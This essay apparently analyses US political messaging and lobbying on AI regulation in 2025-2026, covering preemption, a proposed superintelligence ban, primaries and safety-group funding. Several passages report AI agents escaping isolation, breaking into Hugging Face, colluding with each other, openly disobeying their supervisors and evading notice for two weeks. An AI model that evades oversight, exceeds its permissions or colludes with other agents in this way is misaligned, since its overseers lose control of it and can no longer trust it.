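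The signatories gave larger threats half a sentence near the end. They warned that the harms of unregulated AI could range from raising rents to violating civil rights "and even" to "aiding in cyber attacks on critical infrastructure or the production of biological weapons". The same words were in the May letter. The signatories mentioned "unpredictable safety risks" but not extinction or loss of control.

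Limiting the mention of bioweapons to a few words may have helped hold the coalition together. Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI, which both want rules against catastrophic risk, signed alongside the AI Now Institute and DAIR, which regard much of the talk about such risk as industry hype.

House progressives argued against preemption without mentioning catastrophe. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) surveyed its members, and a supermajority voted to oppose any preemption language in the defence bill. Its statement cited inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes, teenage suicides and chatbots with few protections for minors, and warned of a vacuum that would allow "Big Tech to run rampant".

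Legislators also heard other arguments. Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other whistleblower advocacy groups wrote that preemption would endanger insiders at AI companies and the state safeguards those insiders had helped bring about. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, praised SB 53 as a common-sense law in a letter (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). More than 290 state lawmakers from both parties objected to losing their own powers (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*).

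Leading with present harms accurately described what was at stake. By the caucus's count, 38 states had adopted or enacted around 100 AI measures in 2025, and very few of those concerned frontier models. A safety group that signed the letter was defending SB 53 by defending the other state measures too. The message therefore fit the policy much better than it does when an advocate presents a frontier safety plan as a remedy for deepfakes.

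When Congress dropped preemption from the defence bill in December, Democrats had little reason to support it, whatever the message. Republicans had proposed it, the industry wanted it, and Democratic state governments stood to lose by it. The outcome therefore does not prove that the message worked on Democrats. Most Republican senators had also rejected the moratorium in July, when all but one of the senators who voted opposed it, and attacks on Big Tech from the left can have persuaded few of them.

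### A harder case in June 2026

The next attempt had a Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. States could still have regulated how companies deploy it. In return, the largest developers would have faced federal transparency rules like those safety groups had won in California and New York.

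Demand Progress's third letter, with more than 130 signatories, appears in full in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. This time a bioweapon is the first example in the central argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The sponsors say that states may regulate what an AI system does once it is in use.
2. Suppose a state forbids a system to help someone build a bioweapon. The developer can comply only by training the model to refuse, since filters added afterwards are a weak last defence.
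3. Training is development. So the company can tell a court that federal law cancels the state's rule.
4. The same goes for a rule against generating images of child abuse, or against refusing loans because of race.
5. An attorney general with a small budget, facing years of litigation on this point, may never bring the case.

The signatories also complained that the bill would not make any company "keep a dangerous product off the market". A safety advocate might make the same objection to SB 53. But the accompanying press release, Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), went back to suicides, deepfakes and chatbots that flirt with children, and left out the bioweapons.

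The letter is dated 18 June, about a month before news of the break-in at Hugging Face, so progressive groups were already willing to use catastrophic misuse of AI as an argument, at least when it supported a legal point. They did not mention a model escaping from its developer.

### What Sanders said before the incidents

Sanders met Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky in February 2026. On 20 February he appeared with Ro Khanna at a Stanford event called "Who Controls the Future of AI: The Oligarchs or The People?", as San José Spotlight's *Bernie Sanders warns about AI tsunami at Stanford town hall* (2026) reported. Five days later he gave a long Senate speech on AI.

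Most of Sanders's speech in the Congressional Record (2026) is what one would expect from him. He asks who is pushing AI and who will benefit, and names Musk, Bezos, Ellison, Zuckerberg and Thiel. He says AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, and asks how people will live without wages. He worries about teenagers who use chatbots for companionship and about a data centre the size of Manhattan.

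But Sanders also said twice in the speech that AI may be an existential threat. Researchers he had recently met in California told him that the companies were building the plane while flying it, and Geoffrey Hinton had told him there was a real chance of humans losing control. Sanders admitted that this might sound like science fiction. He did not name the researchers, so it isn't clear from the speech whether Soares and Yudkowsky changed his mind, although the timing fits.

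Sanders proposed halting new data centres, which suited all his concerns, from electricity bills to extinction. This was the proposal that worried Anton Leicht. The draft bill his office published in March (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, including its question about whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also quotes a later call for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute organised both. A progressive senator's bill therefore included, almost unchanged, a safety group's plainest warnings, which had annoyed AI ethics researchers in 2023.

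Sanders kept speaking about AI through the spring. He made a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. On 29 April he held a panel at the Capitol with American and Canadian researchers, and Chinese scientists joined online. He said there that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes" (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, 2026). David Krueger, one of the panellists, praised him in *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders* for speaking "loudly, CLEARLY, publicly" about extinction.

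Other leading progressives were not yet doing the same. At the end of May, Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) profiled five of them, including Sanders:

- Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had shown a congressional hearing jars of brown water from a Georgia county with a Meta data centre.
- Khanna wanted to hire a million people for public works and technical training.
- Elizabeth Warren proposed taxing AI companies and data centres.
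- Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine, had yet to publish an AI policy.
- Sanders himself, on stage with Platner, summed up the function of AI in one sentence as "to replace human labor".

Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told the same reporters that people were right to fear AI would make a few billionaires richer and put millions out of work. So by early summer, candid warnings had reached one very receptive senator and had perhaps helped to shape his bill. They had not spread far among his allies, and he did not always repeat them to crowds.

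### The escape of OpenAI's agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for answers to an assignment from OpenAI. They were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that they acknowledged to each other that they were disobeying their supervisors.

According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release quotes one agent writing "We've found other agents!" and another writing "We should obey collective".

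On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models had all escaped, and asked them to pause. He cited the break-in and that week's news that someone had used AI to create new viruses. He then quoted the companies' promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its safety procedures could not keep up with its models, and OpenAI and Meta had made similar commitments in 2025. "That moment is here," he wrote, and he threatened legislation if the companies did nothing.

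Sanders made an accountability argument about catastrophe. He asked the companies to keep their promise to stop building AI that nobody can control, much as SB 53 makes developers follow their own safety plans.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced their legislation on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios thought Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The main provisions, as set out by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, are these:

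- a permanent ban on developing or deploying artificial superintelligence
- a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models
- supervision by that agency of the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown
- up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
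- a policy of seeking international agreements so that nobody else builds superintelligence either

The definition is broader than the name suggests, covering any system that can match human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban might have applied to Astra, which was already on sale.

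Sanders and Casar combined warnings about extinction with criticism of corporate power. In September Sanders objected to letting a few "Big Tech oligarchs" decide what becomes of humanity. A line highlighted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) also joins the two themes, with humanity's future at stake and Big Tech executives writing their own rules. Casar complained that advanced AI was less regulated than the average food truck. The two progressives used one theme to make the other more alarming, although much of the debate about messaging treats catastrophe and accountability as rivals.

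Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who said the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity." Cappelletti also notes that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, so it is mainly evidence of what progressives were now willing to say.

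Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, responded to the same events with a much weaker bill. He and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar made their announcement. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, had endorsed Gottheimer earlier in the year. The break-in evidently made rogue AI an acceptable subject for a moderate with industry support, but it did not lead him to propose binding rules.

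### Messages or events?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill. He wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Leigh Phillips, writing in Jacobin, says the escapes prompted Coxon to leave. Coxon cannot have inspired the bill, since it had already been announced, but he may have increased support for it before Sanders and Casar unveiled the details.

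By 15 September Wimbish and Dayen were describing congressional Democrats as hysterical and blaming Coxon's statement for the panic. Their hostility makes their account fairly good evidence that something had changed. The next day 20 organisations sent the Senate the letter, published by ARI, that warned of catastrophic and possibly existential risks. The signatories cited whistleblowers' accounts and the summer's incidents.

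Eight of those 20 organisations had also signed Demand Progress's letter against preemption in June, and seven of the eight, including Common Cause and Public Citizen, do not work mainly on AI safety. The eight make a useful comparison because they wrote to the same Congress twice, three months apart. Casar offers a similar comparison.

| | Before the break-in became public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
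| Bernie Sanders | February: calls AI an existential threat and proposes a halt to data centres | September: proposes a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Greg Casar | May: warns about billionaires and lost jobs | September: co-sponsors the ban and says superintelligence could cost American lives |
| Demand Progress Action | June: signs a letter that mentions bioweapons but not loss of control | September: signs a letter about models that escape human oversight |

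Sanders changed the remedy he proposed, while Casar and Demand Progress took up a new subject, loss of control. Safety groups had been explaining loss of control since 2023, so if explanation alone had been enough, Casar and Demand Progress might have taken it up sooner. The comparison is imperfect because the June letter was about state powers and the September letter was about frontier rules, which would account for some of the difference in wording. No union signed the September letter, although the American Federation of Teachers and the Service Employees International Union had both signed the June one.

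The earlier messages probably had some effect too, because somebody had to tell legislators that a break-in by a thousand agents was a sign of worse to come and more than an embarrassing security lapse. Sanders quoted Yoshua Bengio, who had been giving that warning for years, calling the incidents a "wake-up call". Advocates who had already briefed an office were in a good position to explain the news, but nobody has compared the offices that had such briefings with those that did not.

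Coxon's resignation is hard to classify because it was both an event that reporters covered and a statement of extinction risk as plain as Soares could want. The statement probably carried weight because Coxon gave up a job at a leading company to make it. A lobbyist who repeated his words would not have the same effect.

On 24 November, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be safely released. The next day, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected responses from four senators. Mark Kelly of Arizona compared AI with nuclear weapons and asked for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called putting the matter off until next year "absolutely indefensible". Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted Congress to act, and Sanders again asked for a pause.

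Kelly, Schatz and Van Hollen were all responding to insiders' fears, and none of the remarks Mills quotes from them mentions jobs, children or data centres. None of the three was among the progressives Axios had profiled in May. Kelly's request for independent examiners is close to the audits that safety groups had sought for years and lost in California. The election was over by then, so the senators were not simply seeking votes that month, though Mills points out that the issue was gaining ground among Democratic leaders ahead of the 2028 presidential race.

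### An experiment with state legislators

Congress is too small, and its members talk to each other too much, for a clean experiment. Political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran one on state legislators instead, published in 2023 as *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. Working with an AI policy think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of them. They randomly assigned legislators to versions of the email that told a story about AI, offered expert information, or, for comparison, did neither. They then measured engagement, such as whether a legislator's office followed links to further material.

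Legislators engaged more with the stories and the expert information than with the comparison email, and the stories did about as well as the expert information. This is a little surprising, since one might expect legislators to prefer experts on such a technical subject. It suggests that advocates can use either a good story about a real person or the backing of eminent scientists, without losing engagement by choosing one over the other.

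This design is much stronger than a comparison of dates because the researchers assigned the emails at random. But a click is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, and a staff member may have been the one who clicked. The researchers also ran the experiment before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday politics, and they did not compare messages about extinction with messages about corporate accountability. Stories can support either frame, since Adam Raine's death concerns a company's product and the account of agents finding each other on a message board concerns loss of control.

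### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The most expensive fight over AI in the Democratic primaries took place in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring from a safe seat. Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, was one of the favourites to replace him. His campaign ran the advertisement featuring Adam Raine's parents.

Bores's opponents used his past job at Palantir against him. Palantir sells data analysis software to the government, including the immigration authorities, and many progressives distrust it. The attack also appealed to dislike of Big Tech, so voters who felt that way could find reasons both to oppose Bores and to support him. It was an odd attack because the biggest spender against Bores, the super PAC Leading the Future, had Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale among its donors, The Next Web reported.

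Leading the Future had spent more than $7 million against Bores by the week before the vote. The final figure was $8.2 million, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. That was 29% of what the super PAC and its affiliates had spent on the elections by mid-October, and about 33 times what the Guardrails Alliance spent supporting him. Other groups also supported Bores, including one that Anthropic funded and a committee that received $3.5 million from a cryptocurrency billionaire.

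Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. One loss can't show that voters didn't care about AI or that the advertisement with the Raines failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bores would have received 30% of the vote without the advertisement and got 34% with it, while Lasher got 38%. The advertisement would then have been very effective even though Bores lost.

Even voters who agreed with everything Bores said about AI might have preferred another candidate for other reasons. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) describes the contest as several referendums at once. Lasher had worked for Nadler and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and both endorsed him, as did many of the district's Democratic clubs. George Conway, a former Republican, campaigned on opposing Donald Trump. Nina Schwalbe had expertise in public health, and Jack Schlossberg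 is John F. Kennedy's grandson.

In any case, the result was not much of a victory for the industry, because by October Lasher was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. If both leading candidates would regulate AI, the choice between them is weak evidence of whether voters want regulation, and even weaker evidence of which argument for it they prefer. The primary also took place in June, before the escapes, so it can't show how voters would have responded to a candidate who could point to them.

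### The threat in the Guardrails Action letter

Some of the pressure on Democrats was more about who was paying for their campaigns than about what AI might do. In April the Tech Oversight Project, which monitors technology companies, and 13 other organisations asked Democrats endorsed by the super PAC Leading the Future to disavow its support. The coalition included groups working on AI safety, children's safety and disability rights. Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) based its argument on the super PAC's links to the Trump administration and the danger that preemption posed to children. Jimmy Gomez of California was among the Democrats it named.

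On 7 October Guardrails Action, the sister organisation of the Guardrails Alliance, threatened in a letter reported by Gold to mobilise against politicians who would not commit to safety regulations. The same morning Curi named the three targets of the alliance's $1.2 million advertising campaign, all backed by Leading the Future. Two were Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona. The third was Gomez, who faced a democratic socialist, Angela Gonzales-Torres, in Los Angeles.

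A politician can give in to such a threat without holding any particular view about AI, which suits a coalition whose members disagree about extinction risk. But a candidate who endorses "safety regulations" under pressure can later choose the mildest version. The threat's strength also depends on the money and votes behind it, and $1.2 million across three districts averages $400,000 each.

Casar was trying something similar within his party. He said in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (1 October 2026) that the effort to make Leading the Future "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby whose money many progressives refuse, was having an impact. Hashim and Irwin found that the super PAC had reported no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation, and a spokesman for Ron Conway, a Democratic donor, said that Conway regretted giving.

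Hashim and Irwin attribute this to several causes, and progressive campaigning is at most one of them. OpenAI staff had objected to Brockman's donation, and Democratic donors disliked the super PAC's partisan moves. Most importantly, in their view, the rogue AI incidents left the super PAC defending positions that voters would no longer accept. It had even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, which depends on funding from the safety side, but official filings show the absence of donations.

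### What candidates said, and what voters did

Democratic candidates disagreed about whether AI was a safe subject. In mid-September, the environmentalist Bill McKibben urged them to take a stand in *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse* (2026). Two days later, Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'* (2026) included a complaint that candidates were avoiding a popular issue because they feared attack ads from AI super PACs. If so, the industry's money was influencing what Democrats said even where it didn't change who won.

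Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, sided with McKibben. In October, three weeks before the election, he called for a ban on superintelligence and on AI systems that improve themselves, and described AI as "the existential crisis of our time". A Senate nominee in a closely divided state would probably not have said this a year earlier. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a rush of competing legislative proposals from Democrats who expected to win Congress and did not want Republicans to pass their own bill first.

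The November exit poll that Gage cites suggests that candidates were right to expect interest, but it cannot distinguish voters who feared rogue agents from voters who were angry about their electricity bills. Wins or losses in the three districts that Guardrails chose would not show which frame moved votes either, because all three races also involved other issues and other spending. To find out, a campaign would have to show different advertisements to randomly chosen groups of voters in the same district and then ask how they voted.

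In late November Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, set out his own plan for regulating AI. He told Axios that voters hate the technology because they fear losing control. He could have meant control over their jobs, their children's schooling or AI itself, and a candidate who wants support from unions, parents and safety groups has little reason to be more specific.

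## Was the reframing opportunistic?

Candidates who stay vague about why AI frightens people are doing what candidates usually do. Critics expected more of AI safety groups, and many suspected that the groups had taken up workers, children and Big Tech only because those subjects were useful. The charge of opportunism combines four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

- The groups did not care about the harms they cited. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, said roughly this about a ControlAI campaign against deepfakes.
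- They hid their main motive. Nate Soares thinks this made SB 1047 look "fishy", and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI calls such silence dishonest.
- They hid who was paying them. OpenAI suggested this about Encode and other critics. Marc Andreessen, whose firm helps to fund the industry super PAC Leading the Future, dismissed efforts to publicise AI's risks as "propaganda" and blamed "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer.
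- They would drop their allies' demands once they had what they wanted. Few people have said so outright, but Astral Codex Ten gave progressives some reason to suspect it after the SB 1047 fight, by hoping that socialists would now treat people who fear AI catastrophe as "potential allies of convenience".

### Did the groups care about present harms?

Encode worked on present harms before it worked on catastrophic risks. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, at 15, to oppose Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have required courts to replace cash bail with tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a trial or face another arrest. Research shows that such tools absorb biases about race, age and class, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). That November, 56% of voters rejected the measure.

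In *About Me*, an early page on her website, Revanur described her activism as a fight for fair AI, especially in criminal justice. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, an unfriendly profile that says the group wants "censorship" of AI, gives the same account of Encode's origins and names the left-leaning Omidyar Network as its first funder. Encode took up the issue of biased algorithms in 2020, when ChatGPT did not exist and no legislature was considering a frontier AI bill, so it can't have chosen the issue as cover for such a bill.

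The charge of opportunism makes more sense in reverse, since a civil rights campaigner might ask whether Encode moved away from biased algorithms when it took up catastrophic risk and dropped "Justice" from its name. Its later funders include the Future of Life Institute, but Encode's *Donate* page gives no dates or amounts, so it doesn't show whether the money came before or after the change of emphasis. Encode had not abandoned the old cause completely, as in November 2025 it signed the letter against federal preemption that began with hiring, housing and policing.

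ControlAI has a weaker record. Before it began briefing legislators about extinction, it ran a campaign against deepfakes. Commenting on Alfour's LessWrong essay, Habryka called the campaign misleading, complained of cherry-picked statistics, and guessed that ControlAI's real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour replied that deepfakes make fraud and sexual abuse much easier, that most people find this abhorrent whether or not they have heard of extinction risk, and that the full argument was in a separate report.

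But Alfour had also written that ControlAI began with short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", and the group stopped campaigning on deepfakes when it found a strategy it liked better. Deepfakes were clearly not why the organisation existed, though this doesn't prove that its staff were indifferent to the victims.

The Future of Life Institute paid for the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, according to Purdue University's *Future of Life Institute*. A research database is not much help in lobbying for a frontier bill, so the grant suggests some interest in deepfakes for their own sake, though one grant is weak evidence of the institute's priorities. The charge of opportunism applies less to the Center for AI Safety because it seldom based its case on present harms. When it wrote to California legislators in April 2024, it quoted its own statement on extinction.

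Some critics care more about where the money went than about whether the groups were sincere. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a world where people neglect the risk of drones hitting airliners and pay recent graduates to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, Dustin Moskovitz's grantmaker, had directed $336 million to AI safety research.

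This fairly describes the donors' priorities, since they did think catastrophe mattered most. But someone who gives mostly to malaria charities may still want a cure for cancer, and research grants don't reliably show what a lobbying group believes. Greenwood's dog comparison was also less apt by September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

People can also change their minds. According to Astral Codex Ten, runaway superintelligence was the only danger large enough to foresee in 2010, and smaller ones, including inequality made worse by AI, became clear later. Outsiders will struggle to tell a change of mind from a change of tactics, because both tend to happen when an issue becomes popular.

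### What did they tell their own supporters?

One way to look for a hidden motive is to compare what a group told progressives with what it told its own side at about the same time.

In 2024, the account of SB 1047 given to legislators matched fairly well the one given to people already worried about AI. Legislators could read about extinction in the committees' published analyses. After the veto, an Astral Codex Ten post told readers who already worried about AI that the bill was meant to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes". The post also joked that Economic Security California Action, the bill's progressive sponsor, "isn't part of our conspiracy". A progressive who read this might have felt used, but the post was public, and its author was a sympathetic blogger, not one of the sponsors.

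The letters supporting the bill were more explicit than its text, which Soares thought was not explicit enough. A voter who read only the statute could have missed what worried some of its sponsors most, but the committee papers made it clear to any legislator who read them.

Encode's two letters on SB 53 in 2025 differed more, since only the August letter to legislators mentioned loss of control. Encode clearly chose its reasons to suit its readers. But the state labour federation had signed the August letter, so Encode wasn't hiding its fears from its most important progressive ally.

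By the spring of 2026 the difference had widened. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute signed the forty-organisation letter on workers, which contained no requests about catastrophic risk. In April AI safety organisations, perhaps including some of these three, joined the appeal to Democrats to reject Leading the Future. The passages that Tech Oversight Project publicised mention rising costs, children, jobs, deepfakes, immigration raids and "surveillance pricing" (using personal data to decide what to charge each customer), but not catastrophe.

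That July, Encode gave organisational support to *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the government to help slow AI development. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the conservative Stanford Review, Wang (2026) presents this support as part of a premeditated campaign. But Wang also quotes an open acknowledgement of Encode's help, which would be unusual if the campaign were secret.

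An ally who looked could therefore find out what these groups feared. But an ally could not tell from the joint letters how much more the groups feared catastrophe than the problems listed there. Alfour considers this a serious omission. He thinks that if people at a policy organisation believe in extinction risk, it is "bad and dishonest" for them not to make that abundantly clear.

Alfour also reports that experts advised ControlAI to speak of "downside risks" and focus on "current issues". This is useful testimony that some people in the field recommended silence as a tactic, but he does not name the experts, and he was arguing that his own organisation's approach was better than theirs.

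The clearest case of leaving out the motive was in election advertising. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, grew out of an effort by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson, who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Republican Chris Stewart. It funds a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. In Texas, Jobs and Democracy ran an ad for the Democrat Colin Allred, and Defending Our Values ran one for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that neither ad mentioned AI, and that the network's ads seemed to support or criticize Donald Trump depending on the audience.

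Leading the Future did the same, praising one candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and another for fighting MAGA. It probably avoided mentioning AI because voters distrusted it. A group that wanted to regulate AI had much less reason to hide its purpose, and probably left the subject out because other issues won more votes. Either way, someone who watched the Allred advertisement could not tell that it came from a campaign about AI, let alone one concerned with catastrophe.

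### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, for his private communications about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating. A sheriff's deputy served the subpoena as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, Goldman (2025) reports that Encode received a subpoena too.

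OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Encode had filed a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, and six of them had no part in the case, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. OpenAI asked for information about their donors and for all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg.

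Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was working with the group. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about who really funds them.

Encode replied that Musk does not fund it and that it would not hand over any documents. By October, Calvin said, OpenAI had not responded. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a small group that watches AI companies, said he would happily have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded his group. Instead, he said, OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. Joshua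 Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

OpenAI had a right to ask whether a rival was paying its critics. But it offered little evidence of this, and its demand for every message about a state bill went well beyond that question. OpenAI also had an interest in the bill, SB 53. It had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements. Kwon said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how it fitted with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

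### Who was paying?

Kwon was right in a narrow sense. Encode names seven foundations and funds that support it, but it does not name individual donors or give any amounts. It says it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. It accepts gifts from those companies' ordinary employees.

The list also shows the limits of a rule about direct donations. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which funds Encode, so some of Musk's money may have reached Encode indirectly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also funds Encode, and its main donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Encode's rule covers executives but not investors. Nobody has shown that either man influenced Encode's work, and Encode discloses both funders on its website.

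The Center for AI Safety's main funder was also public knowledge. In July 2024 Goldman reported that Open Philanthropy funded the center, and quoted Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, commenting on a list of SB 1047 supporters linked to effective altruism: "EA just doing EA things." Dan Hendrycks, the center's founder, had a more direct conflict of interest. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave away about $20 million of shares in an AI company after opponents used them to discredit his lobbying. He was also advising Musk's AI company, xAI.

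Public First Action, Carson and Stewart's organisation, is harder to defend. As a "social welfare" nonprofit it does not have to name its donors, and Urwin calls it a dark-money group in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it was giving the group $20 million. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, and Anthropic had not yet given more. So more than $60 million, about three-quarters of the total, had come from other donors, most of whom could legally stay anonymous.

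In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million, and said that neither gift could be used to influence an election. The sums are consistent with that promise:

- Public First Action gave its three super PACs $15.4 million, $7.9 million and $1 million, by Koltai's account of their filings, or $24.3 million in all.
- It had more than $60 million from donors other than Anthropic, so it could cover the $24.3 million without touching Anthropic's money.

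But a donation restricted to public education can still increase a group's election spending. Suppose a group has $60 million of its own and plans to spend half on education and half on elections (the numbers are invented). If a company gives it $30 million for education only, the group can spend that on education and all $60 million of its own on elections. This doubles the election budget while meeting the company's condition. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network. The company's condition did not apply to that donation.

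Campaign Legal Center treats Anthropic and OpenAI's backers as one small "Big AI" elite that is paying to shape its own regulation. That fairly describes their method, although the two sides wanted different laws. A progressive who objects to corporate money in politics has reason to object to Public First Action, even if its policies are better than its opponent's.

Conservative journalists went further in the autumn of 2026. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, objected that Anthropic's allies supported supposedly independent organisations. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration was also attacking effective altruism at the time for promoting AI "doom".

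Wang looked into Guidelight AI Standards, which had also supported *Pacing the Frontier*. One of its leaders, Page Hedley, had held an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and worked for Longview Philanthropy, which once received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. The other, Steven Adler, had donated to Jobs and Democracy. Wang found these links on LinkedIn, in election filings and on the organisations' own websites. They show that people in a small field know each other and share funders, but not that anyone planned a crisis.

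Williams's *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) starts from the same closeness to the industry as Wang does. Wang thinks the network is powerful enough to force a slowdown, but Williams thinks it has grown too close to AI companies to stop them. Williams's worry is more relevant to unions and consumer groups, which already know that safety groups want to restrain AI but need to know whether those safety groups would oppose Anthropic.

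### Whose demands disappeared?

Leicht feared that a broad coalition would trade away the rules on catastrophic risk. A union might instead fear that safety groups would lose interest in everyone else once they got their frontier AI law. The bills and joint letters give some idea of what happened.

| Date | Document | Rules on catastrophic risk | Allies' demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | SB 1047, final text | Audits, shutdown, no release of models with unreasonable risk | CalCompute, whistleblower protection |
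| September 2025 | SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports | CalCompute as a plan, narrower whistleblower protection |
| November 2025 | Letter against preemption, led by Demand Progress | Half a sentence near the end | State laws on hiring, housing, chatbots and deepfakes |
| Spring 2026 | Letter from labour and its allies | None | Protection from employers' use of AI, and freedom for states to go further |
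| June 2026 | Letter against the Great American AI Act, led by Demand Progress | A bioweapon as the main example | State powers over images of child abuse and biased lending |
| September 2026 | Letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation | Binding standards and mandatory audits | Whistleblower and child chatbot rules, as secondary measures |

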